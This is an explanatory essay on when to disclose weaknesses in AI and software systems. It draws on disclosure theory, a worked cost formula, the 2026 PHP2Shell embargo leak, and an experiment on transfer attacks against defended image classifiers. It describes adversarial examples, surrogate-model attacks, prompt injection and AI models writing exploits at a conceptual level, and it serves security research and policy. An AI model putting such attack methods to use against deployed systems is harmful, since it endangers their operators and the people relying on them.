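# Disclosing the weaknesses of AI systems when attackers can read the disclosure

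## Who learns what when a weakness is published

In computer security, disclosure means telling other people about a weakness in a system. Researchers and software companies have argued for decades about how to do it, because a good description of a flaw helps both the people who have to fix it and anyone who wants to exploit it. The same problem arises with AI systems, which misread images, follow instructions they should ignore and give answers their developers tried to block. People who run, buy or regulate such a system, or live with its decisions, need to know when it fails, but attackers want the same information.

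A hypothetical port uses driverless trucks to move containers. Each truck has a camera system that recognises people and obstacles and stops the truck in front of them. In tests, the system misses about one obstacle in five when the sun is low and shines into the lens. This is a *failure mode*, meaning a describable way a system goes wrong and the conditions that cause it.

The port's operator can act on this the same day, by parking the trucks around sunrise and sunset or routing them so that they never drive into the sun. The safety regulator can restrict the trucks' hours, ask the manufacturer why its own tests missed the problem, and look for the same weakness in other makers' trucks. (Both are *overseers*, meaning anyone responsible for checking or limiting a system, including auditors and legislatures.) Somebody who wants to wreck a truck learns when to leave an obstacle in its way,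 and may guess that a bright lamp at the right angle would have the same effect at noon. How much he gains depends on what he already knew. A dock worker who has watched the trucks brake late every evening for a month learns nothing from an announcement, but the operator may have blamed the tyres and would now learn the real cause.

### Detail, audience and timing

The port has options besides publishing everything or keeping quiet. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a disclosure's effect depends on what knowledge people share, with whom, and when.

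A disclosure can, in increasing detail, state that a flaw exists, describe when it appears, explain how to trigger it, or supply a working attack that a stranger can use unchanged. The port's operator needs to know when the trucks fail, but not how to make them fail. The manufacturer's engineers need the method because they have to reproduce the failure before they can tell whether they have fixed it. A working attack, here a lamp with its brightness and angle already set, adds little for a skilled attacker but helps an unskilled one a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have found it themselves. Ready-made tools extend that zone to people with very little skill.

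Someone who knows of a weakness can tell only the developer, a few operators who promise secrecy, a regulator, or everyone. They also choose whether to disclose it immediately, after a repair, after a fixed delay, or never.

Security researchers have names for the common approaches. *Full disclosure* means publishing the details of a flaw as early as possible, so that potential victims know as much as attackers do. *Coordinated disclosure* means telling the developer first and the public later, after a fix or a deadline. An *embargo* is the agreed period during which those who know about the flaw keep it secret. *Security by obscurity* means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), most of the security community prefers a graded process that ends in some kind of publication to a single public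 announcement. How long the delay should last is a separate dispute, with its own history of reporting deadlines. AI companies have adopted these practices unevenly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies, found that 36% of the vendors had no disclosure channel.

### When secrecy protects a system

The classic argument against obscurity comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for a military cipher in 1883. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and that everything else, including the algorithm, should be considered public knowledge. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys that users could easily change. Petitcolas concludes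 from these two requirements that designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace, because any secret is a place where a system can break.

Kerckhoffs told designers what to assume about the enemy, and a designer can follow his advice without publishing anything. Still, his test is hard for the trucks to pass. The port cannot replace a leaked weakness the way the owner of a leaked key can replace the key. If the port's only defence was that nobody knew about the trucks' problem with low sun, it has no defence once that leaks.

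Armies have often believed that secrecy protects them, as in the Second World War slogan "Loose lips sink ships." Programmers have an opposing saying, that there is no security through obscurity. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to work out when each is right. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by alerting them to something they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem. Together, the two answers give four cases.

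| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: disclosure changes little either way | Open source: disclosure improves security |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence: secrecy improves security | Information sharing: the two effects compete |

Hiding a defence works best when attackers get a single attempt, learn little from it and cannot tell each other what they learned. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), an earlier draft on the same problem, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but catches nobody once people know about it.

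Software meets none of those conditions. Swire imagines a designer who leaves one safe route into a program and sets traps on eleven others, each of which freezes the program for good. An attacker with a single copy would be foolish to try, but an attacker with many copies can keep trying until the safe route opens and then post it on the internet. Patches also reveal weaknesses, because a company that has to explain a patch to millions of users can hardly keep the reason for it from attackers. Swire makes an exception for hidden surveillance, because a burglar can walk past a concealed camera many times without learning anything about it.

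He concluded in 2004 that disclosure tends to help attackers in military settings, where commanders can identify their own side and order it to improve its defences. Disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users whom nobody can reach privately or command. On this reasoning, a public chat model resembles packaged software, since anyone can send it thousands of prompts, note which ones work and share them. The port's trucks are more like the pit, because a saboteur inside the fence may get only one attempt, unless he can buy the same kind of truck and practise on it.

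### The case for openness and a doubt about AI

Hall and her or his co-authors would be wrong to deny that hiding a design can help, and they do not deny it. 

Hall and colleagues accept that a system with every good protection becomes harder to attack if its owner also conceals how it works, but they object to making concealment the main protection. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it, so an owner who hides it is betting that no attacker will look for it. Publication also lets other designers avoid the same mistake.

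Hall and colleagues add three arguments that bear on AI. First, a specification should state what a system does *not* guarantee, so that users can plan for failure or decide against using it. They find that AI researchers have worked more on positive guarantees than on negative ones. Second, outsiders find problems that insiders miss, which programmers sum up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Citing the security expert Bruce Schneier, Hall and colleagues note that this holds only if people actually study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Third, many people cannot opt out of automated decisions, in policing or welfare for instance, so they depend on others being able to check the system.

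The main case history concerns anonymised data. Organisations once published census records, film-viewing histories and student data after removing the names, and critics who doubted that this was safe had little effect. Practice changed after researchers showed that they could re-identify people in the published records, though nobody could recall the data already released. Later work produced differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning precisely about some of these risks.

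This evidence comes more from experience than from measurement. However, *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a reporting system for AI flaws, cites studies of other industries in which disclosure by outsiders improved security and greatly sped up companies' patches. Disclosure can speed up a patch only when the flaw can be patched.

Shevlane and Dafoe base their doubt on that point. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics also borrowed from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published it to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that both sides were reasoning from a field where defence is unusually easy. Programmers can often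 write a patch within weeks, the patch fully fixes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

In other fields, publication can help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would help a country build a nuclear weapon but would not help its neighbour protect itself against one.

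Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often hard to fix because it exploits social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update will stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection is of limited help because developers can train a generator to evade the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

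They were writing about research that people could misuse, such as a voice generator, rather than defects in deployed products. The port can fix its defect by changing the trucks or the timetable, without any change in society. Their argument applies to failure modes only to the extent that those failures are hard to fix.

### A yardstick

A rough formula shows how these considerations trade off. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let *unaided discovery* be the chance that attackers find a flaw without the disclosure, *uptake* the chance that they use it once someone has disclosed it, and *repair* the share of the possible harm that defenders remove because they heard about it. If the flaw stays secret, expected harm equals unaided discovery times the full harm. If it becomes public, expected harm equals uptake times the harm that remains after repair. The full harm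 appears on both sides and cancels, so publishing lowers expected harm when

uptake × (1 − repair) < unaided discovery

Suppose uptake is 0.9. If unaided discovery is 0.2, the unrepaired share must be less than 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, so repair must exceed about 0.78. If unaided discovery is 0.6, repair only has to exceed about 0.33. Defenders can therefore benefit from disclosure with only a partial repair if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, but they need a nearly complete repair if few others would have noticed it.

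The level of detail affects the calculation through uptake. If the port described the low-sun problem without mentioning lamps, and uptake fell to 0.5 as a result, the repair needed at an unaided discovery of 0.2 would drop from 0.78 to 0.6.

People who want to publish a weakness tend to say that attackers would probably discover it without their help, arguing that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that consideration. They think a researcher should ask what the whole field ought to decide, since otherwise each researcher can justify publishing by pointing to the others.

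The formula also assumes that a secret flaw goes unrepaired. Under coordinated disclosure, the developer works on the flaw in private before publication, which reduces the harm still possible once it is public. Publicity can also lead to more repair. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when governments should release information that terrorists might use. Shapiro and Siegel write that public reports by the US Government Accountability Office on weak defences at commercial nuclear plants played a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. The owner of a dangerous plant would pay for only part of the damage from an attack, and so tends to spend too little on preventing one until outsiders apply pressure. Shapiro and Siegel also describe a fingerprint check at the US border. Analysts used published performance data to show that terrorists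 could exploit poor-quality prints, and that taking prints from more fingers when a person's prints were poor would improve the check even against someone who knew exactly how it worked.

Some benefits of disclosure have nothing to do with attackers, and the formula leaves them out. Swire lists an "accountability effect", in which openness lets outsiders verify that a system's owner complies with the law. A customer who knows about the weakness in low sun can buy a different truck, and a manufacturer who expects customers to find out has a reason to test at dusk before selling. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude such benefits from their framework and say that it should be only one input to a decision about publishing, so publishing can be right even when a disclosure fails the yardstick.

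### Why flaws in learned models are harder to repair

A software flaw usually begins as a programmer's mistake, which a programmer can often correct with a small change to the code and send to every user. A learned model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit data, so the truck's model has no line of code about low sun to correct. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) observe in *Securing AI* that such a system rarely has a simple, local error to fix. The truck's engineers may suspect that the training images included too few sunsets. To find out, they have to collect more images, retrain the model and test it again, including on everything it used to do well.

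A repair may be only partial, even when it takes extensive training and makes the system less accurate. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers against subtle noise patterns that make them misidentify pictures. The winning entry needed additional training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. The same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. If harm is proportional to the attacker's success rate, repair in that case was below one half, which fails the yardstick when unaided discovery is 0.2 and may pass when it is 0.6.

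Developers sometimes decide that a repair is not worth the money. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but did not fix it, because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. A repair can also create another weakness. For example, a defence against images that hide a tank may make it easier to trick the system into detecting a tank where there is none. Developers of language models can now put a separate filter around a model and update the filter without retraining the model, but the filter stops only the attacks it recognises and leaves the underlying flaw in place.

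*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that failures may transfer from one model to another, and *FLARE-AI* says that universal flaws often affect several models or providers at once. A researcher who reports such a flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed, and when that company announces its fix, attackers learn what to try elsewhere. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes coordination centres that would route each report to every party concerned, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model. More people would then have to keep the embargo.

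Other flaws exist only in one user's copy of a system. A phone that adapts its face recognition to its owner may accept a deceptive image that does not fool another phone, and the owner cannot tell from a version number whether the phone is at risk. Lohn and Hoffman therefore wanted disclosures to include working attacks, so that users could test their own systems. They thought the danger was small because attacks on learned models were unreliable outside the laboratory. That judgement is harder to defend now, because attackers can write an attack on a language model in ordinary words, without having to control lighting or camera angle. In prompt injection, for example, they hide instructions in material that the model reads.

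*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* calls it an open question how deep the difference from software goes. Conventional computing has also had flaws that were hard to fix. Fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in computer hardware, came slowly and made machines run more slowly. Such flaws are exceptions in conventional computing but may be normal for learned models, and Lohn and Hoffman conclude that disclosures should reach users and their security staff as well as vendors. They contrast this with the British government's policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", which rests on the view that fixing one hole in such software brings no security benefit. Under that policy, the port might never be told about the problem with low sun, although its operator could park the trucks at dusk without a patch.

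## Software flaws: reporting deadlines, rediscovery and the PHP leak of 2026

Coordinated disclosure developed around ordinary software. A researcher who finds a flaw, such as one that would let a stranger run commands on other people's servers, describes it privately to the developer and usually attaches a demonstration.

The developer's engineers then try to reproduce the flaw, and often cannot. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, published 15 flaws between July and October 2026. In the same period, it worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation, a nonprofit that funds some of the language's development, says AI-assisted research has brought in far more reports than before.

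If the flaw is real, the engineers write a fix and check that it does not break programs that relied on the old behaviour. They reserve an identifier in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws, so that everyone will use the same name for the flaw. Companies that package the software for their own customers may get the fix early, and they join the embargo. On the agreed day the developer releases the fix with an advisory, a notice of which versions are affected, how serious the flaw is and what to install.

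Once a fix is released, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, so anyone who has not installed the fix is in more danger than before.

### Who sets the deadline

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps when a researcher cannot reach a developer, or when one flaw affects many companies' products. The US Defense Department's research agency set it up in 1988, after a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The centre finds the right people, passes on the report and tries to get everyone to publish on the same day. Its policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, except in unusual cases.

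Google's Project Zero team looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Since it started in 2014, it has given developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the technical details. If a fix comes out in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Developers get only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws much earlier. About a week after reporting a flaw, it would publish the names of the developer and the product, the date of the report and the date its 90-day deadline expires. It wanted to warn companies that build other people's code into their own products, because a finished fix often reaches those companies' customers late.

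Critics objected that such a notice tells attackers where to look and leaves them nearly three months to search. Project Zero replied that a notice without technical details would not materially help anyone find the flaw, though it conceded that some developers would get unwelcome attention and no benefit. The reply is convincing for an enormous program such as Windows, which attackers already search constantly, but less so for a small piece of code that few people had thought to examine. AI has also made searching a named product much easier.

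The best-known evidence that publicity speeds up fixes comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010). It combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, to see when developers released patches and whether the flaws were already public. Disclosure raised the chance that a developer who had not yet released a patch would do so at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Open-source developers were faster than others, and developers responded faster to severe flaws. The study could not randomly assign which flaws became public early, and those flaws may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also measured only when patches came out, not how many users installed them or how many attacks they prevented.

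### How often two people find the same flaw

A long embargo is riskier if somebody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often that happens.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 attacks, each using a flaw that the software's developer did not know about when the collection's owners found it. They checked which flaws had since become public, and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

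In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied developers' records of more than 4,300 flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. They looked for signs that more than one person had reported the same flaw, and estimated that people rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. For Android, the estimate was about 20% within 90 days.

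Much of the gap arises because the teams had access to different kinds of flaws. The owners of RAND's collection wanted flaws that would stay secret, so they had good reason to keep obscure ones. The flaws in *Taking Stock* came from heavily tested products, where many people use similar tools to seek the same rewards. Some of them will report the same flaw within weeks of a new release. The two teams also counted rediscovery differently. In RAND's study, Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that became public, so they missed any second finder who kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted second reports to the developer, but they also missed anyone who found a flaw and told nobody.

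The choice between these rates matters because the yardstick uses them as a proxy for unaided discovery. With uptake at 0.9, publication requires a repair of about 0.94 at RAND's one-year rate and about 0.78 at a rate of 20%. Both estimates predate AI systems that could search code for flaws by themselves, so neither is a good guide to 2026.

### Flaws that governments keep secret

Governments also find flaws, some of which are useful for spying. The US government decides which ones to reveal through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board drawn from the intelligence agencies, the military, law enforcement and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. The members ask how many people use the product, how likely a rival is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They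 weigh the answers against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work, and vote if they cannot agree. If they keep a flaw secret, they reconsider it every year. Some flaws never reach the board, because an agreement with a seller or an ally can restrict what the government may disclose.

A secret can also be stolen. The National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, the group published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Many owners had still not installed the fix.

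### How AI found the PHP flaws

In 2024 a developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed that PHP could mishandle its memory if a request used up its allowance at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to turn this into an attack. Every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes on many outside developers. The security team needed consensus to choose a fix and could not reach it, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation later called the delay a "structural failure".

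On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models OpenAI otherwise restricts (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). Calif found an attack with a language model's help on 1 August, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), and reported it ten days later. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault on the same day. A stranger without an account could use the flaw to run commands on a server. Wiz, a security company owned by Google's parent, used its own AI tool and models from Google and OpenAI to find another way to attack it, which it reported on 24 August.

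The faulty code had been in PHP for more than a decade before several teams reported it within two weeks. One case is not enough to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered, and these teams were not fully independent, since Calif was working under OpenAI's programme. However, similar models pointed at the same code will tend to find the same faults, and attackers can use such models too. The case also shows that a working demonstration can raise the priority of a fix. The PHP team had known about the fault for two years, but made fixing it the top priority only after Calif, OpenAI and Wiz showed how serious it was.

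### How the embargo broke

Researchers nicknamed the two related flaws PHP2Shell. The companies involved tried to keep them secret until they could publish them with a fix for both, because AI models can write attacks so quickly. Everyone had agreed to publish on Thursday 22 October.

On Tuesday afternoon the flaws' CVE identifiers began to circulate online. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the first public mention to Hacker News, a forum for programmers. A user there cited a "reliable source" who expected an announcement on Thursday about two PHP flaws of the highest severity. Later that day the security firm watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user had not known of any restrictions.

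At that point the public knew the product, the number of flaws, their severity and the planned date, which was slightly more than one of Project Zero's early notices would have revealed. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif soon published, by mistake, a video of its attack working against several targets. Copies kept circulating after Calif deleted the video, and the PHP Foundation says the copies sped up other people's efforts to write an attack. The Foundation examined several attempts that evening and found none that worked.

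Early on Wednesday Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, published software containing it. Attackers could study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. The Foundation accuses Chainguard of breaking the embargo, and the company did not respond to Greig's request for comment. PHP's developers had still been packaging the fix when the rumours started. They released it that Wednesday, one day early.

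At least one outsider may have known about the flaws before they were public. On 17 October, three days before the first public mention, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on one of its decoy servers. Amazon could not tell how the sender had learned of them, which may have been from someone under the embargo or through independent discovery.

The first attempts to exploit the flaw came within hours of the leak. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a request resembling an attack that reached the firm's decoys at about 22:00 UTC on Tuesday, about seven hours after the identifiers began to circulate and sixteen hours before the fix. Defenders also acted on the leak. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security company had a filter in place nearly four hours before PHP released its fix, and that the filter blocked its first request within half an hour.

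### Sites that went offline

Website owners could also protect themselves by switching their sites off. Hundreds of sites went offline on Wednesday. The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*), and the BBC also acted to protect its services. The Dutch cybersecurity agency took itself offline as a precaution. The operator of Wikipedia took down some systems until it could patch them, and the Internet Archive went offline briefly. Banks in Japan did the same, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

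Many owners could not simply install the fix, because PHP's developers had released it only for version 8.2 and later and no longer supported older versions. The internet-scanning firm Censys counted about 2.6 million machines running PHP, about 1.5 million of them with a reported version that had no fix. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive one.

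### What attackers managed to do

Attempts to exploit the flaws rose sharply once the fix was out. By Thursday the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reviews the evidence up to 26 October. A Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had documented 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

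Two days later, the Israeli security firm Dream reported that an attacker had taken over 25 servers on 25 October, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the attacker, whom Dream suspects of links to China, found about 19,000 firewalls of one make on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 in four countries, and tried an attack written for that product. Dream found AI coding tools on the attacker's machines, along with nearly 40 scripts whose style suggested that AI had helped to write them.

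On the same day, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded the first two attacks that the company had confirmed as successful, after more than 200,000 attempts against its decoys. Many of those attempts were probably crude, and some may have hit decoys that were not vulnerable, so the figures do not give a success rate for real websites.

The press called the month "Black October". In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. The low damage does not settle the question, because the shutdowns and rushed updates removed many targets. A reliable attack was also possible. The security firm Trail of Bits built one and kept it private, and its chief executive said it worked on standard server configurations. But the firm had already been auditing PHP, so attackers starting from the leak may have needed longer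 to build one.

### Can AI attack before defenders patch?

When the fix came out, the security researcher Costin Raiu spoke of a "race to exploit" and expected attackers to break into every vulnerable web server. Other experts warned that AI models could work backwards from the fix with little effort. Published details already helped such models in 2024, when Fang, Bindu, Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws with the published description and 7% without it.

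In the PHP case, attackers started trying within hours and succeeded in about five days, judging by the earliest break-ins on record. The people who developed the attacks in RAND's collection had typically needed 22 days to get one working after finding a flaw. The comparison is loose, though, because Dream's attacker may have known about the flaws before the leak, and we can't tell from the AI tools on his machines how much time they saved him.

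Most owners of websites running supported versions of PHP could install the fix on Wednesday, four days before the break-ins that Dream reported, so they had time if they acted promptly. The firewalls ran PHP 8.0, which PHP's developers no longer supported, so their owners probably had to wait for the firewall's maker to adapt a fix and send it out. Project Zero introduced its early notices because of delays like this. A faster attacker does the most damage where a fix has to pass through several companies, or where nobody is going to write one.

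AI can also help defenders write the fix. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems write attacks and patches for flaws that the systems could not simply have looked up. The tests used five software environments. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unfixed, and the fifth was a protocol they had altered for the study. Seven AI systems had up to three hours per task to write either an attack or a patch, and a patch also had to keep the software working. The researchers' automatic tests scored each result from 0 to 1.

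| Environment | Average attack score | Average patch score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The systems did better at patching in two environments and better at attacking in three. Attacks and patches had to meet different standards, so the size of each gap means little. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well rather than a random sample. The results depended on the model: Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attacks and 0.22 for patches, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 for attacks and 0.23 for patches. In a separate test on 209 already public flaws, two of three systems succeeded more often at attacking than at patching.

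Heldt and colleagues told some of the systems where in the code to look, which raised the average patch score in three of the five environments. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the same kind of hint improved one attack out of seven, worsened two and made no difference to the other four. Seven comparisons are too few to show that hints are harmless, and the study did not measure how long a system takes to turn a hint or a patch into a working attack.

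They did test what happens after a patch. In 117 rounds, an AI defender changed the code and an AI attacker, which could read the change, responded. The attacker won 115. That figure overstates the attacker's skill, because a patch that broke the software also counted as a win for the attacker. The researchers examined only five rounds closely. In one of them, the attacker read a patch that had stopped the original attack and found a way around it. In a separate analysis of 524 cases where a defender had blocked the original attack, another attack still worked in 92.

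The defending systems often failed to notice such problems. They claimed to have completely repaired unpublished flaws in 12 cases with a known score, but nine of those patches scored below full marks. Human developers also miss problems. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reports that researchers disclosed another PHP flaw in November 2026, a month after website owners had rushed to install the first fix. The new flaw reopened the route PHP2Shell had used.

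## An experiment on telling attackers whether a model is defended

The rumour that broke the PHP embargo gave no technical details. An AI developer that discloses only that its model has a defence seems to give attackers even less. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested whether this information alone can make an attack more successful. They concluded that it sometimes can, although the loss they measured was never much more than one percentage point.

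### Attacks made on a substitute model

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker shifts the colour values of many pixels in a picture of a dog by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the model confidently labels the picture a cat. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects the answer and shift every pixel in the direction that makes the right answer less likely.

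Attackers rarely have a copy of a company's model. They can learn about it by sending it thousands of pictures and studying the answers, but the company can limit how many pictures it accepts. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker avoids both problems by working on a *surrogate*, a model of his own that does a similar job. He alters a picture until it fools the surrogate, then sends it to the target. This often works because models that learned the same task from similar data tend to share weaknesses. Someone trying to fool the port's trucks could practise on a free image-recognition model and hope that the trucks' camera system makes the same mistakes.

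The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Other defences clean each picture before it reaches the model, or try to detect and reject altered pictures.

Many defended models are free to download, so an attacker can use one as his surrogate. He therefore has to decide whether to practise on a defended or an undefended model, and the better choice may depend on the target.

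### Matching the defender's choice

Fenaux and colleagues collected 190 public image classifiers and dropped nine that did not work with every attack. They used 18 of the remaining 181 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Some of the models sort the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, and the others sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

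The experiment used nine published attacks. An attack could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Each test measured the share of altered pictures that the target mislabelled. That share includes pictures the target would have got wrong anyway, so the table also gives the error rate without an attack. The other figures are averages over the nine attacks, using a defended surrogate from the middle of the RobustBench ranking.

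| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

In every row, the attacker does better with a surrogate of the same kind as the target. A wrong guess reduces his success by about 50 points against an undefended CIFAR-10 model, but by only 6.5 against a defended one and 2.5 against a defended ImageNet model. Some of the stronger attacks depend more on the match. VNI-FGSM, for example, raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 3.4 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 with a defended one. Earlier tests of transfer attacks had used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were.

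The attacker did not need to know which defence the target had. Fenaux and colleagues used each of ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the weakest to the strongest, as a surrogate. A surrogate's own resistance to attacks had no consistent relation to how well its adversarial examples worked on other defended models.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a separate study, found the same pattern in ImageNet models. Undefended surrogates raised attackers' success against an undefended target by 35 points on average, and defended surrogates raised it against defended targets by 6.4 points.

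### A game with invented numbers

To measure how much disclosure harms the defender, Fenaux and colleagues modeled attack and defense as a game. The defender picks a defended or undefended model, the attacker picks a defended or undefended surrogate, and the attacker's success rate is the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. In the Nash game, both sides choose without seeing the other's choice. In the Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees that choice before picking a surrogate. The harm from disclosure is any increase in the attacker's success rate from the Nash game to the Stackelberg game.

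An example with invented numbers shows where such a cost can come from. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 70% | 20% |
| Defended surrogate | 30% | 60% |

If the attacker can see which model the defender uses, he will match his attack to it. He then succeeds 70% of the time against an undefended model and 60% against a defended one, so the defender's best option is to use the defended model.

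Now suppose the defender tosses a coin to decide whether each picture goes to the defended or the undefended model, and keeps the result secret. An attacker who uses a defended surrogate has a success rate of half of 60% plus half of 30%, or 45%. With an undefended surrogate, his success rate is half of 20% plus half of 70%, which is also 45%. This is 15 points lower than the 60% he achieves when he knows every picture goes to the defended model, even though half of the pictures now go to a model with no defence.

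The defender could announce that it tosses a coin without helping the attacker, because an attacker who knows the odds still succeeds 45% of the time with either surrogate. If the defender also announced the result of each toss before the attack, the attacker would choose the matching surrogate every time and succeed in 65% of cases, the average of 60% and 70%. The defender would then do better to always use the defended model, which would lower the attacker's success rate to 60%, still 15 points higher than if the results were secret. In terms of Kerckhoffs's principle, the odds are like the algorithm, which can be public, and the result of each toss is like the key, which must stay secret.

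Publishing the odds helps attackers unless the defender has chosen them well. If the defender used the defended model 80% of the time, attacks made with a defended surrogate would succeed in 54% of cases, and those made with an undefended one in 30%. An attacker who knew the odds would choose the defended surrogate, while one who didn't might choose the undefended one.

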